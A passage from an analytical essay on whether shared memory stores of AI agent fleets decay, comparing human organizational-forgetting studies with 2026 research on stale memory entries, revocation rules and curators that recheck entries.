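The companies that build agent memory treat its decay as an engineering problem, though none sets out all six premises. Mahes comes closest to making the case for whole fleets, and says that hundreds or thousands of agents already share state at Anthropic and its customers. Mahes acknowledges that their stores were going stale and proposes more computing as the remedy, by analogy with models that answer better when they think longer, but doesn't say how much computing a store needs as it grows. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold when the legal AI company Harvey tested dreaming, but it credits this to agents remembering workarounds for file types and tools. Those are new lessons, so the result is little evidence of whether dreaming repairs old ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Dosu all sell products, and a memory vendor sponsors Bronsdon's newsletter.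 These commercial interests are a reason to want independent measurements of how well the tools work, though not to doubt the descriptions of how they work.

In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. It might do this through written summaries, direct sharing of internal representations, or edits to its own weights. Patel expects "perfect knowledge transfer", with everything that millions of copies know "perfectly preserved, shared, and given due consideration". He gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work.

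If he is right, the essay supports the premises about copying and about corrections reaching everyone. It barely addresses memory decay. Perfect transfer preserves whatever a copy believed, so a fleet that preserved "prices are in cents" would be wrong from June onwards. Merging knowledge into the weights could make this worse, because a fact stored there has no record of its source and no expiry date.

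Patel comes closest to the problem when he draws on the writer Gwern Branwen, who suggests that corporations age partly because they can't replicate themselves, even over time. Patel thinks AI firms will be able to. He also takes from Branwen the point that a firm's internal planning needs a slower outside check, which profits and losses provide in a market, and he warns that a firm that grows too large may drift away from market realities. Profits and losses would be a very imprecise guide for curating a memory. If the retailer planned its spending around revenue figures a hundred times too small, it would soon learn that something was wrong, but it couldn't tell from its losses which entry to revoke.

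## How far the record of human organizations applies to AI fleets

Economists and management researchers have measured how quickly wartime shipyards, pizza stores, aircraft plants and ambulance companies lose what they learn, which they call *organizational forgetting*. Whether their findings apply to AI fleets depends on why organizations forget. If the main cause is that experienced people leave, the findings have little bearing on agents that an operator can copy. But fleets face the same problem if organizations forget because the world changes and what they know stops applying.

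### A learning curve that can go backwards

Most of these studies start from a learning curve, which relates a firm's productivity to its experience. In the simplest version, experience is the total number of units the firm has ever produced, and each doubling of that total cuts the cost of a unit by a fixed percentage. This version rules out forgetting because, as López and Suñé point out in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, cumulative production can never fall, so predicted productivity can only rise.

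To allow for forgetting, researchers replace the running total with a stock of experience that can shrink:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

where K(t) is the stock at the end of period t, q(t) is what the firm produced during that period, and λ is the share of the old stock that carries over. If λ is 1, nothing fades and K is simply the running total. A second equation connects the stock to performance:

ln c(t) = a − b ln K(t−1) + other factors

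where c(t) is the cost of a unit, or the time a job takes, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly experience lowers the cost. Researchers look for the values of λ and b that together best fit the firm's actual costs. A firm that stops producing keeps a share λⁿ of its experience after n periods, so small losses add up quickly. A loss of 5% a month leaves 54% after a year, and a loss of 5% a week leaves only 7%.

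A firm's output can fall by much less than its experience. If each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20%, losing half the stock of experience raises costs by 25%. A firm that keeps producing also replaces some of what it loses. If it produces q each period and retains a fraction λ of its experience from one period to the next, the stock settles at q/(1−λ), just as the number of sound entries in a memory store levels off once losses equal additions.

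The estimate of λ depends heavily on periods when production slows. If costs rise after a slow period, the equations fit best with a low λ. But a shortage of parts could raise costs at the same time, and unless the researcher controls for it, the increase will look like forgetting.

### Ships, pizzas and airliners

The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that knowledge acquired through production depreciated rapidly, and that cumulative output significantly overstated how long learning lasted. In a passage quoted by the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, puts their estimate of the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At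 those rates, a yard that stopped building would have 3% to 14% of its knowledge left after a year.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the National Archives to account for changes in product mix and try other forms of the learning curve. He found much slower forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave 69% to 48% of the original knowledge after a year. Hidalgo summarizes this as losing half in about a year, but that is true only near 6% a month. At 3%, it takes almost two years.

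The shipbuilders may also have learned less than their output suggests. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that output per worker rose impressively at Calship, one of the largest yards, but that the yard was also using more capital and the quality of its ships was falling. He measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. A simple learning curve counts the whole rise in output per worker as learning. If that makes b wrong, the λ fitted alongside it may be wrong too.

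Pizza stores are a useful contrast because the work is simple and the records are frequent. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) studied a year and a half of weekly data from 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by 10 franchisees of the same corporation. The cost of making a pizza fell significantly as the stores gained experience, even though the knowledge behind this depreciated rapidly, so organizations can keep improving while they forget quickly.

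The third classic case is Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. An influential 2000 study by the economist C. Lanier Benkard found substantial forgetting in its production. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (2012) that simpler explanations fit at least as well. Two of them had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, another manufacturer, and knew how the company's MD-80 production line ran.

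Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes the economists' two tests. In the first, they examined strikes, when supervisors keep the line going without the usual workers. At both companies, costs rose slightly around a strike and then quickly returned to normal, which the economists attribute to individual workers getting rusty. In the second, they added variables that earlier studies had left out, including strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may ask the manufacturer to take replacement parts from unfinished planes. With these variables included, the model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without any organizational forgetting, and forgetting played a much smaller role in the L-1011's costs.

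This weakens the L-1011 as evidence of forgetting, but Lockheed may still have forgotten some of what it learned. The economists lacked Lockheed's data on parts shortages and had to use a proxy. A strike is also a mild test of forgetting, since the managers stay and keep practicing.

### Separating the people from the knowledge

The comparison with AI depends most on how much of this forgetting comes from people leaving. The early studies looked for an effect of turnover and mostly found none. According to López and Suñé, Argote and colleagues found that hiring and firing made no significant difference in the shipyards. The researchers who studied the pizza data did not confirm an effect of turnover either, although they still suggested it as a possible cause.

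*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) explains why these tests could miss it. If one firm replaces a highly experienced paramedic and an otherwise identical firm replaces a beginner, both record the same turnover rate, but the first loses much more experience. Measuring that loss requires a record of what each person had done before leaving.

David and Brachet had such records for ambulance crews in Mississippi. They analyzed 139,651 calls to injured patients from 2001 to 2005, using crews' work histories going back to 1991. They measured performance by the time from dispatch to arrival at a hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Treating each company as a single unit, they found that 70% of its experience carried over from one quarter to the next, so about 24% was left after a year.

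David and Brachet then split the stock of past experience between paramedics who stayed and those who had left. Each quarter, 77% of the stayers' experience carried over, but only 37% of the leavers' did, which comes to 35% and 2% over a year. They attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover, assuming that an average paramedic is replaced by someone with no experience. When they used hiring and separation rates instead, as the earlier studies had, the effect of turnover disappeared once they compared each area only with itself over time.

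Paramedics forgot quickly, but the effect on their performance was modest. A paramedic with 50% more experience took about 40 seconds less per call. If that relationship holds for larger changes, losing three quarters of one's experience would add a little over two minutes. That delay could matter a great deal to a badly injured patient, but the paramedic would still be far from performing like a beginner.

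Hiring can also lower a firm's average experience, even if nobody leaves or forgets. If three beginners join three workers who have each worked 100 shifts, average experience drops from 100 shifts to 50. López and Suñé followed a line of workers cutting salted codfish with mechanical saws, recording who worked each of 225 shifts. For most of the first period, about three permanent workers ran the line. When demand rose, the firm brought in temporary workers, who cut slowly because they were afraid of the blade, and productivity fell even as the line's cumulative output grew. The firm had bought no new equipment and made no meaningful change to its products, so the new workers are a plausible cause of the fall.

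In *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, Agrawal and Muthulingam examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from ordinary practice and 13% of the gains from deliberate projects. They lost less when the knowledge was built into technology than when it was in routines or people's heads.

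| Case | Measured loss | Left after a year without renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues | 15% to 25% a month | 14% to 3% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson | 3% to 6% a month, possibly zero | 69% to 48%, possibly all |
| Ambulance companies, David and Brachet | 30% a quarter | 24% |
| Car-parts suppliers, Agrawal and Muthulingam | 16% a year from practice, 13% from projects | 84% and 87% |

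The last row measures lost quality gains, while the others measure lost experience, so the suppliers did not necessarily forget more slowly than the ambulance companies. The first two rows concern the same thing, and they show how much an estimate can change when someone finds better records.

### Which causes a fleet shares

*Turnover* is far higher in a fleet than in any ambulance company, because an instance lasts only as long as its session. But the entries an instance wrote are just as useful after it ends, and a new instance of the same model has the same trained skills. The fleet therefore avoids the largest measured cause of forgetting, but only for knowledge that reaches the store. Adding instances also doesn't dilute experience the way hiring did on the codfish line, because each new instance can read everything the others wrote.

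An operator can also replace every instance at once by moving to a new model, a kind of turnover no human firm has. The entries survive, but they were written for the old model. Suppose the retailer's old model made mistakes in long reports, and an entry tells agents to split any report of more than 200 rows. The new model can handle 2,000 rows, but it follows the advice and wastes time. A check triggered by changes in the retailer's database wouldn't catch this stale entry, because nothing in the database changed. The entries may also leave out a step that the old model always took unprompted and the new one doesn't. An operator could look for both problems by running the new model on the same tasks with and without the old store.

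*Unwritten know-how* is a smaller problem for agents in one respect. A codfish cutter loses dexterity without practice, while a model keeps its trained skills because its weights stay fixed. But anything an instance works out and doesn't record is still lost to the other instances. David and Brachet note that failing to record experience makes both kinds of human forgetting worse, because the people who stay can't refresh their memories and newcomers have nothing to consult. For a fleet, the write-before-query barrier limits how much better recording can help.

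People get rusty during a *break in production*, but the retailer could switch its fleet off for six months and find every written entry unchanged. Prices, suppliers and software would have changed in the meantime, though, and no agent would have been working to notice. The operator's own rules can also cause forgetting through disuse. Under GitHub's 28-day limit on unused entries, a fleet that stopped work for a month would return to an empty store.

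None of these studies measures *hoarding* separately. An employee who is the only person able to run a system has a reason not to write a manual for it, which is to protect their job. Copies of a model working for one operator have no jobs to protect, so they probably avoid most hoarding. Hoarding remains a problem between companies. A supplier's fleet may have information about a product change weeks in advance, and its operator may have good commercial reasons not to share it with the retailer. Privacy rules can also stop agents within one company from reading each other's entries.

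With *poor search*, an organization still has the knowledge but nobody finds it. López and Suñé cite research suggesting that networks of colleagues help a firm store and retrieve knowledge. When someone leaves, a document may stay on the server with nobody left who remembers where it is. Researchers can't distinguish this from real loss using a learning curve, because both raise costs. A fleet can search far more text than a person can, but as its store grows, similar entries make the right one harder to find.

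*Change in the product or the world* is the cause that fleets share most fully. In the University of Illinois' *Research* news release about his study, Agrawal says that when a supplier changes what it makes or how it makes it, the earlier improvements are "no longer valid" and the firm has to revisit them. This is very close to a stale entry. The 16% and 13% figures don't separate losses caused by such changes from losses caused by people forgetting or leaving.

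If turnover caused 62% of the forgetting in the ambulance study, at most 38% could have come from a changing world, and some of that must have been ordinary fading of skill. But this rough upper bound comes from one workplace and is probably a poor guide to a retailer whose database changes every month. Treating an injured person and driving to a hospital are fairly stable tasks, and researchers like such settings partly because performance is easy to compare over time.

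Forgetting can also benefit a human organization. David and Brachet point out that losing an experienced worker hurts a firm less when technology changes, because much of what that worker knew has become obsolete. Turnover sometimes rids a firm of outdated knowledge and habits without anyone planning it. Entries in a shared store don't disappear on their own, so a fleet that escapes ordinary forgetting has to remove outdated ones deliberately.

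### Stores that people maintain

Wikipedia and software documentation resemble shared agent memory more than a shipyard does. Their knowledge is already text, it outlasts the people who wrote it, and many readers depend on it. Both have people who try to keep them correct.

Wikipedia has long had several of the tools that the engineering view relies on. It keeps earlier versions of its pages, so editors can undo bad changes. Articles cite sources, editors can mark passages as out of date, and bots remove obvious vandalism. The English edition has grown to more than seven million articles in about 25 years despite needing constant upkeep, although that count doesn't measure how many of their sentences are still true.

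Vandalism is also easier to detect than stale sentences, because it involves an edit, and a bot can compare the page before and after. A sentence can go stale without any edit. When a town elects a new mayor, somebody will probably update the article about the town, but an article about a local bridge may go on describing the former mayor's plans to repair it, because few people read it and nothing on the page has changed. The speed at which Wikipedia removes vandalism is therefore poor evidence of how quickly it corrects stale sentences. A better measure would come from checking a random sample of sentences against current sources and finding out when the false ones stopped being true. The sentences should also be weighted by readership, since a mistake on the town's page does more harm than one on the bridge's.

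Software documentation has the advantage of usually being on the same computer as the software it describes. If a programmer renames a function, code that still uses the old name stops working, and a test will usually reveal this, but a manual that uses the old name causes no error. Some projects therefore run the examples in their manuals as tests. Python includes a tool for this called doctest, which runs an example and compares the result with the one printed in the text, so an outdated example fails as outdated code would.

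This works for statements that a program can execute. It doesn't work for "this is the fastest method for large files", which may stop being true when somebody improves a different method. An agent could write a speed test for that sentence and run it after every change, and do the same for thousands of other sentences that no programmer has time to test. Fleets may therefore do better here than the human record suggests, because people often neglect documentation when checking it is tedious but possible. But neither people nor agents have a test to run for a statement about why a customer prefers one supplier.

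The car-parts study gives some evidence for building checks into the work. Gains from process improvement projects faded over time, but those from quality assurance projects did not. Quality assurance generally involves procedures for making sure that work meets a standard, so the gains may have lasted because people kept carrying out those procedures. This is a guess, and the suppliers' procedures were not stores of text, but the explanation fits the difference between a manual that someone wrote once and one whose examples run every day.

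### What the precedent can support

Human rates of forgetting can't be used to predict how fast an agent store will decay, because each λ combines several causes in a particular workplace, and a fleet has a different mixture of them. The ambulance figure, for example, doesn't mean that a fleet will lose three quarters of its knowledge every year. Even for the Liberty ships, the estimates range from losing nearly everything in a year to losing perhaps nothing.

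The case with the best data on individuals favors the engineering view, since most of its forgetting came from turnover. But it covers one industry in one state, where turnover is high and the work leaves companies little freedom to match people to tasks. David and Brachet expect turnover's share of forgetting to vary with the task and the market. Still, using organizational forgetting as evidence about AI requires showing that a substantial part of it remains when nobody leaves and everybody writes things down, and the classic studies don't show this.

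Firms could probably also prevent some of their forgetting. An ambulance company could keep more of its paramedics by paying them more, but it may prefer to accept slower runs. Some remedies also conflict. David and Brachet observe that flexible schedules may persuade people to stay, while strict ones prevent the long gaps in which skills fade. A firm may therefore accept a good deal of forgetting even when it has strong incentives to perform well. The sixth premise of the lasting-brake argument, that human organizations have tried hard to solve the problem and failed, is partly wrong because firms tolerate some forgetting that they could prevent.

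The precedent gives some support to the weaker claim that upkeep is permanent. Suppliers had to return to improvements that had once worked, and both Wikipedia and software manuals need correction for as long as people rely on them. Copying agents doesn't stop a product from changing. The precedent gives much less support to the claim that learning has a ceiling. The pizza stores lost knowledge rapidly but still got cheaper at making pizzas, and the equation for λ produces a fixed limit only if a firm's output stays level. The case for a ceiling needs evidence that growth makes experience expire sooner, and no study of ships, pizzas or ambulances tested this.

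## Whether a curator can tell that an entry is out of date

The engineering view depends on curators being able to recognize outdated entries. This ability matters more because, in experiments, small models often follow an old entry even when they also have a newer one.

### The harm from one outdated entry

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two language models numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. For each of 74 questions, the models first saw the current fact and three unrelated statements. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact and asked again. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where a right answer became wrong, the model gave the outdated value.

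The smaller model did worse when it read more. When a keyword search picked statements from a list of 455, accuracy fell from 45% with a limit of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) to 32% with a limit of 512, even though the search found the current fact every time. At least for this model, giving the agent more of the store to read is no substitute for removing outdated statements.

These figures may overstate the danger for a company's own data. The researchers used invented updates, and the outdated version was often true in the real world. In one example, the memory first lists Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which he was, and later lists Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training rather than on the outdated entry. That would not happen with a fact such as whether a particular retailer stores its prices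 in cents, because no model learned it in training.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When the only source of an answer was a stale memory, such as a user's "usual airline" that had since changed, the models acted on it 92% to 100% of the time. This is hardly a failure of reasoning, because nothing in the prompt showed that the memory was out of date. In other scenarios, the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar that listed a meeting in Room B when the memory had it in Room A. The smallest model then followed the memory 19% of the time, and the three larger ones almost never did.

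But the larger models did worse when the researchers made the stale note look newer than the calendar. In the most misleading version, the smallest model followed the note 63% of the time and the largest followed it every time. Dating the note just one day later than the current information caused most of the effect. The larger models were better at reading dates and relied on them. The retailer's entry from the old backup, which has a fresh date but a false value, would probably mislead them in the same way.

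The researchers also compared two remedies. When the prompt contained both the stale and current values without labels, the four models answered correctly 37% to 49% of the time. Labeling each item with its source and date raised accuracy to between 72% and 95%, with the larger models gaining most. Removing the stale item raised it to 95% for the smallest model and 100% for the others. None of these models is close to the frontier, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger ones, but the results suggest that it is better to resolve a conflict in the store than to leave it to each reader.

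The damage to a whole system depends on how often outdated entries reach its agents. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), the pass rate was 75.8% when the retrieved text was clean and 6.0% when it included harmful stale text. If a share π of retrievals includes such text, the overall pass rate is

(1 − π) × 0.758 + π × 0.060

In the comparison, π was 27% for one system and 8% for another. The formula predicts a gap of about 13 percentage points between the two systems, and the observed gap was 12.

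### When nobody mentions the change

An *explicit conflict* occurs when new information directly denies or corrects an old entry, as in "prices are no longer in cents". An *implicit conflict* occurs when new information makes an old entry false without mentioning it. *STALE*, the benchmark of 400 such scenarios, divides them into two types. In a *co-referential* conflict, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who said she lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for her new apartment in Portland. In a *propagated* conflict, a change to one fact undermines a different one, as when a user who cycles to work later asks how to recover from a broken leg. For the retailer, news that the company has closed its Dutch warehouse could undermine an entry that says Belgian orders arrive the next day.

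The researchers hid each pair of statements in a long history of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in all. They then tested each system with three queries per scenario, 1,200 in total:

- *State resolution* asks directly whether the old belief still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- *Premise resistance* takes the old belief for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
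- *Implicit policy adaptation* is an ordinary request that depends on the change, such as asking for a commuting plan for the week.

The table gives the share of queries that each system handled correctly. In each pair, the first figure is for co-referential conflicts and the second for propagated ones.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
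| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The best model without special memory software scored only 55.2% overall, but the direct question is closest to a curator's job, because a curator can ask whether an entry still holds without a user who assumes that it does. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92% and 69% on that test. All the models in the benchmark date from March 2026 or earlier, so current models can probably do better.

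A curator also has to know which entries to check. A new remark about a warehouse could affect any of thousands of entries, and comparing it with all of them would take a lot of computation. When new information arrived, LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems the researchers tested, retrieved the three most similar entries. These included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged that only 3.3% of those outdated entries needed an update.

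CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, checks for outdated entries when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. It files each entry under a category, such as health or commuting. When a new conversation suggests a change, a model reviews entries in the same category, entries in other categories the change might affect, and the most similar entries elsewhere. It decides whether to keep each entry, mark it stale, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown. When answering a question, the agent may rely only on entries that are still active. With the same weak model, GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

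Most of that improvement came from direct questions and false premises. On ordinary requests CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without it, so marking an entry stale doesn't guarantee that an agent will act sensibly on the change. Each scenario also contains an entry that really has become outdated, so the benchmark would barely penalize a curator that marked far too many entries as stale. Such a curator could do well on direct questions and false premises.

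*StaleBench* gives an idea of how much that mistake can lower accuracy. In one test, a model edits the store as each new fact arrives. When GLM-4.6 made the edits, an agent reading the store answered 98.0% of questions correctly. When a smaller model made them and wrongly deleted facts, the agent scored 80.7%. The search problem also affected GLM-4.6. When new facts used a short form of a name, the search often missed the older entry under the full name, and the agent's score fell to 81.3%.

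More recent results suggest that implicit conflicts, unlike changes that leave no trace in the store, may become easier to detect with better models and methods. *TRACE* (2026) reports scores of 91% and 90% on two sets of *STALE*'s propagated conflicts with a Gemini model, compared with 78% and 70% for the best of its three simple comparison methods. It studies groups in which agents leave and later return, so its scores can't be compared directly with the original ones.

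### How revocation works

A curator that notices a contradiction still has to decide when to drop the old entry. A single contradictory observation may itself be wrong, as the note from the retailer's old backup was. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, propose a method that counts the evidence for and against each entry:

1. After each task, the system turns what the agent observed into a conflict key, such as "products table, price column, unit", and a value, such as "cents".
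2. The system compares the new value with any active entry under the same key. If they agree, it adds one to the entry's support count, s. If they disagree, it adds one to its conflict count, f.
3. It estimates how likely the entry is to be valid as q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).
4. It revokes the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. It also revokes the entry if there are at least three observations and the share of recent ones that support it falls below 0.34.
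5. A new value becomes a candidate after three supporting observations, and becomes active if its own q is at least 0.6.
6. The revoked entry moves to an archive, and the system can restore it if the old value becomes correct again.

Suppose eight observations supported the retailer's cents entry before the migration, giving it a q of 9/10. If the system used only q, it would need 21 contradictions to bring the entry below 0.3. The test based on recent observations is meant to avoid this delay. If it covered the last three, two contradictions would be enough, because one success in three is 0.33. But two readings from an old backup would then also be enough to revoke a correct entry. A slower rule would be less prone to such mistakes but would leave outdated entries in use for longer.

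Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when a store is worse than having no memory:

ξη > b

Here ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η is the probability that it follows that entry, and b is how much correct entries raise its success rate. The left side is the loss from outdated entries, and the right side is the gain from correct ones.

The experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues gives rough values for η. Their smaller model followed the outdated statement in 41 of 74 cases, or 55%, and their larger one in 9 of 74, or 12%. Suppose outdated entries turn up in half of all tasks and correct ones raise success by 15 percentage points, so ξ = 0.5 and b = 0.15. With the smaller model, ξη is about 0.28, and the agent does about 13 points worse than it would with no memory. With the larger model, ξη is about 0.06, and the agent does about 9 points better. The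 same store could therefore harm one model and help another. However, Hu and Ramachandran's tests show that η can also rise with model size. If a model always follows an entry that looks newer, η is 1, and the store helps only if such entries turn up in fewer than 15% of tasks.

Zhou and colleagues tested revocation on a series of tasks in which an agent has to choose the right tool, and the right tool changes partway through without notice. During this full reversal, which lasted 40 tasks, an append-only memory, which keeps every entry active, had a success rate of 0.210. An agent with no memory had 0.309, and TEPA had 0.950. TEPA failed about twice per run, mostly while evidence against the old tool was still building up. With revocation switched off, its success rate fell to 0.211.

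A store that replaced the old entry with the latest one also scored only 0.210. It recorded only successes, and agents that kept following the old entry had few to record. TEPA did better because it also counted failures.

The main weakness of this test is that deterministic rules supplied the keys. Each observation came labeled with its task type, domain and input type, so the system could always match observations about the same thing. This removes the hardest part of the real task. In *STALE*'s example, "cycles to work" and "broke my leg" would probably have different keys, so TEPA would miss the conflict. The reversal tests also involved no language models, because a fixed program acted for the agent.

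In a test with errors in 20% of the keys, TEPA's success fell to 0.777, still far above the no-memory baseline. Scattered errors like these probably do less harm than a consistent failure to recognize that two observations are related.

Other tests show how narrow the benefit can be. On questions about single facts that a later statement updates, TEPA scored 0.890, the same as always using the latest entry. On questions that require combining several facts, it scored 0.040, compared with 0.080 for append-only memory. When users' preferences reversed, append-only memory scored 0.138, compared with 0.837 for no memory. Revocation prevented this harm in a version of TEPA that tries out new entries before activating them, which scored 0.872. Over the whole run, however, that version did no better than having no memory.

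### Conclusions that outlive a correction

In June, an agent that still relied on the cents entry might read a price of 19.99 as about 20 cents and record that "most products cost less than a dollar". Revoking the cents entry later would not remove this conclusion from the shared memory.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on later questions was 90.7% when they corrected a fact but kept an outdated conclusion that an agent had drawn from it. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%.

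To find these conclusions, a curator needs a record of what each one depends on. If the record lists every entry the agent consulted, the curator will recheck many conclusions that are still correct. In these experiments, only about a quarter of the dependent conclusions were wrong after a correction. The researchers therefore had a model record only the entries that actually supported each conclusion. In chains of reasoning five steps long, these records pointed to only about half of the dependent conclusions but included 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. Randomly chosen links, equal in number and accuracy, found about two thirds of the wrong ones.

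This works because some of the evidence for a conclusion can be enough by itself. Suppose a customer gets free delivery if she is a member or her order is over $50, and an agent records that she qualifies because she is a member. If her order is only $40, the conclusion still holds and nobody needs to recheck it. If her membership has lapsed, the curator follows the link to the conclusion and has to check the order as well. Chae and colleagues prove that this method keeps the store consistent as long as the agent applies its rules correctly, the recorded evidence is enough to guarantee each conclusion, and every recheck uses all the relevant facts.

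Real conclusions often don't follow from such neat rules. The experiment also assumes somebody has already found the wrong fact and knows its correct value. So it is good evidence that a correction can reach the entries built on the original, but it doesn't help a curator notice that the original is outdated.

### A curator that can look for itself

A curator that can query the world can check an entry without waiting for a contradiction to turn up in the store. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes such a curator, built at Microsoft. After each task, it receives the transcript, the grade and the related entries. It proposes changes to the store, checks anything it is unsure about with tools that can read the environment but not change it, and then writes, narrows or deletes entries. The agents doing the tasks can't change the store.

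One test resembles the retailer's situation. Agents answered 40 questions about a product database whose structure they had to discover, including which prices were in cents and which in dollars. After question 20, an unannounced migration renamed tables, split columns and started marking some rows as deleted without removing them. The researchers ran each setup five times with GPT-5.4. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

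| Setup | Pass rate | Queries per question | Cost of the task agent per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39% ± 4 | 8.8 | $3.38 |
| All earlier transcripts in the prompt | 61% ± 11 | 3.0 | $2.01 |
| Ordinary curation | 70% ± 16 | 5.6 | $1.99 |
| Curation with read-only access | 73% ± 5 | 4.7 | $1.68 |

Having curated memory accounted for 31 points of the 34-point gap between the first row and the last. Read-only access added the other three, which is well within the error bars.

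The results after the migration favor read-only access slightly more. The researchers scored each correct answer between 0 and 1, with higher scores for fewer queries, and tracked the running average. At the migration, this average was 0.541 with read-only access and 0.486 with ordinary curation. By the end it was 0.565 and 0.500, compared with 0.215 for no memory. Because these averages include earlier questions, scores on the last 20 questions alone must have been about 0.59 and 0.51. Read-only access therefore increased its lead slightly, from about 0.06 before the migration to 0.08 after it, but ordinary curation still held up well.

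One reason may be that this migration was easy to notice. If an agent follows an entry that names a table that no longer exists, the query fails, the failure appears in the transcript, and an ordinary curator can learn from it. A column that changes from cents to dollars but keeps its name causes no error. The curators also saw the grader's feedback, which could include the correct answer, and one of the ordinary curator's entries quoted the correct result for an earlier question. Few real fleets are given the correct answer after each task, so read-only access might matter more in practice than it did here.

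The entries show what the checks can do. After the migration, one of the ordinary curator's entries still listed a table called attrs_g3 for agents to use, though it no longer existed, while the curator with read-only access had recorded the table's new name. In another case, the ordinary curator warned agents not to use a certain average but didn't explain what to do instead. The curator with access had worked out which tables to join and which rows to leave out.

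Read-only access also raised average scores when the database didn't change, from 0.673 to 0.748 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.696 to 0.721 with Claude Opus 4.7. On 90 consulting tasks across six document collections, it beat ordinary curation in five of the six. The intervals overlap in many of these comparisons too. Together, the results suggest a small benefit, but five runs per setup are too few to measure it well.

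The costs in the table leave out curation. Suresh and colleagues say they tracked it separately but give no figure, so the results don't show whether the whole system saves money. Compared with ordinary curation, read-only access cut the cost of running the task agents by 31 cents per run, or less than a cent per question. If the extra checks cost more than that, better answers would have to justify the added expense.

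A check after a task also can't catch a change that happens between that check and the next task. If a curator confirms a price at noon and the supplier changes it at one, an agent that reads the entry at two will get the old price. Ren and Zhang's agents reduce this risk by checking an entry when they use it. With a curator's regular checks, agents read fewer outdated entries, but an agent that must not make a mistake still has to check for itself.

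### What a curator can and can't recheck

The strongest results come from entries with a source that software can compare automatically. Concord, the system by Liu and colleagues that recovered the right answer on all 40 tasks, detects edits by comparing file hashes, so no model has to judge whether anything has changed. It then updates the old text or makes the agent read the file again. Liu and colleagues also tried only warning agents that a file had changed. The three models then got only 23 to 31 of the 40 tasks right, so dealing with the old text matters as well as detecting the change.

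GitHub relies on the same advantage when its agents check the lines of code that an entry cites. It calls such problems "hard to solve, but easy to verify". An agent may need a long investigation to find a rule that connects three files, but it can confirm the rule by reading three lines. Copilot also remembers users' preferences, which it can't check against code. According to GitHub's documentation, the system stores them with citations that may include the user's own words, and "uses its best judgment" to decide whether they still apply. A quotation shows what the user once said, but she may have changed her mind since.

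The retailer's store would contain entries of both kinds, and some in between:

| Entry | How a curator could recheck it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prices are in dollars | Query the table and compare a few products with the website | Another migration follows the check |
| Discounts apply before tax | Search past orders for a counterexample | The right kind of order hasn't happened yet |
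| The finance team wants its report on Mondays | Ask the team | It takes people's time, and they may not reply |
| We dropped a supplier because its deliveries were late | Find the message in which someone gave that reason | The message may not give the real reason, or the reason may no longer matter |

A curator can only partly check the discount rule. It can search for exceptions such as voucher orders, but it needs some idea of what an exception would look like, and a thousand seasonal orders wouldn't prove the rule right.

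The entry about the supplier is the hardest to check because a curator can't query for the reason behind a decision. A curator could find out whether the supplier now delivers on time, but that wouldn't show whether the company would use it again, because the manager who made the decision may also have disliked its prices and never written that down. A more capable model might guess the reason better from other records, but if nobody recorded it, those records may contain no evidence of it.

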